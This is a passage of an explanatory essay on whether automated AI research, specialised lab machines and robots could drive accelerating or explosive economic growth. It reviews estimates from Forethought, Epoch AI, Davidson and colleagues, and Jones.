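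For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to lead to still more research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three ways AI progress could speed up further AI progress. Its subjective estimates are about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain the acceleration, 65% that better chip technology would, and 80% that making more chips would. The last two depend on physical work. Specialised machines could help to test new chip materials, but making many more chips also requires factories and electricity.

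Cunningham and colleagues add a wider loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more computing power and data. They expect such loops to work more slowly than improvements in software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the concern that running many AI researchers in parallel may also achieve less than it does in simple models. The same problem arises in laboratories when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

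In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate completely automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors. This leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

Specialised machines might supply the 5%, at least within research. It is much less certain that automation would then spread quickly enough, because each new kind of experiment can require new fixtures, calibration and validation. The simulation is also simple and uses trends in AI progress, so it is better evidence that explosive growth is possible in theory than that laboratory automation would cause it.

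General-purpose robots matter more if the goal is to expand physical production rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that faster technological progress will drive an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial expansion. This would require many more mines, power stations and factories, and much of the work of building and repairing them is too varied for fixed machines. Companies could redesign some of this work around specialised equipment, as they have with factory-made building parts, but they would probably still need people or flexible robots.

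A smaller increase in growth would be much easier to achieve and would still matter a great deal. Living standards would rise about 15-fold in 150 years at 1.8% annual growth, and Jones calculates that they would rise about 50-fold at 2.6%. To reach 2.6%, progress would need to be only 44% faster than before, which specialised automation and AI might achieve together without general-purpose robots. Sustaining that rate for 150 years would be harder, because research output would have to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.
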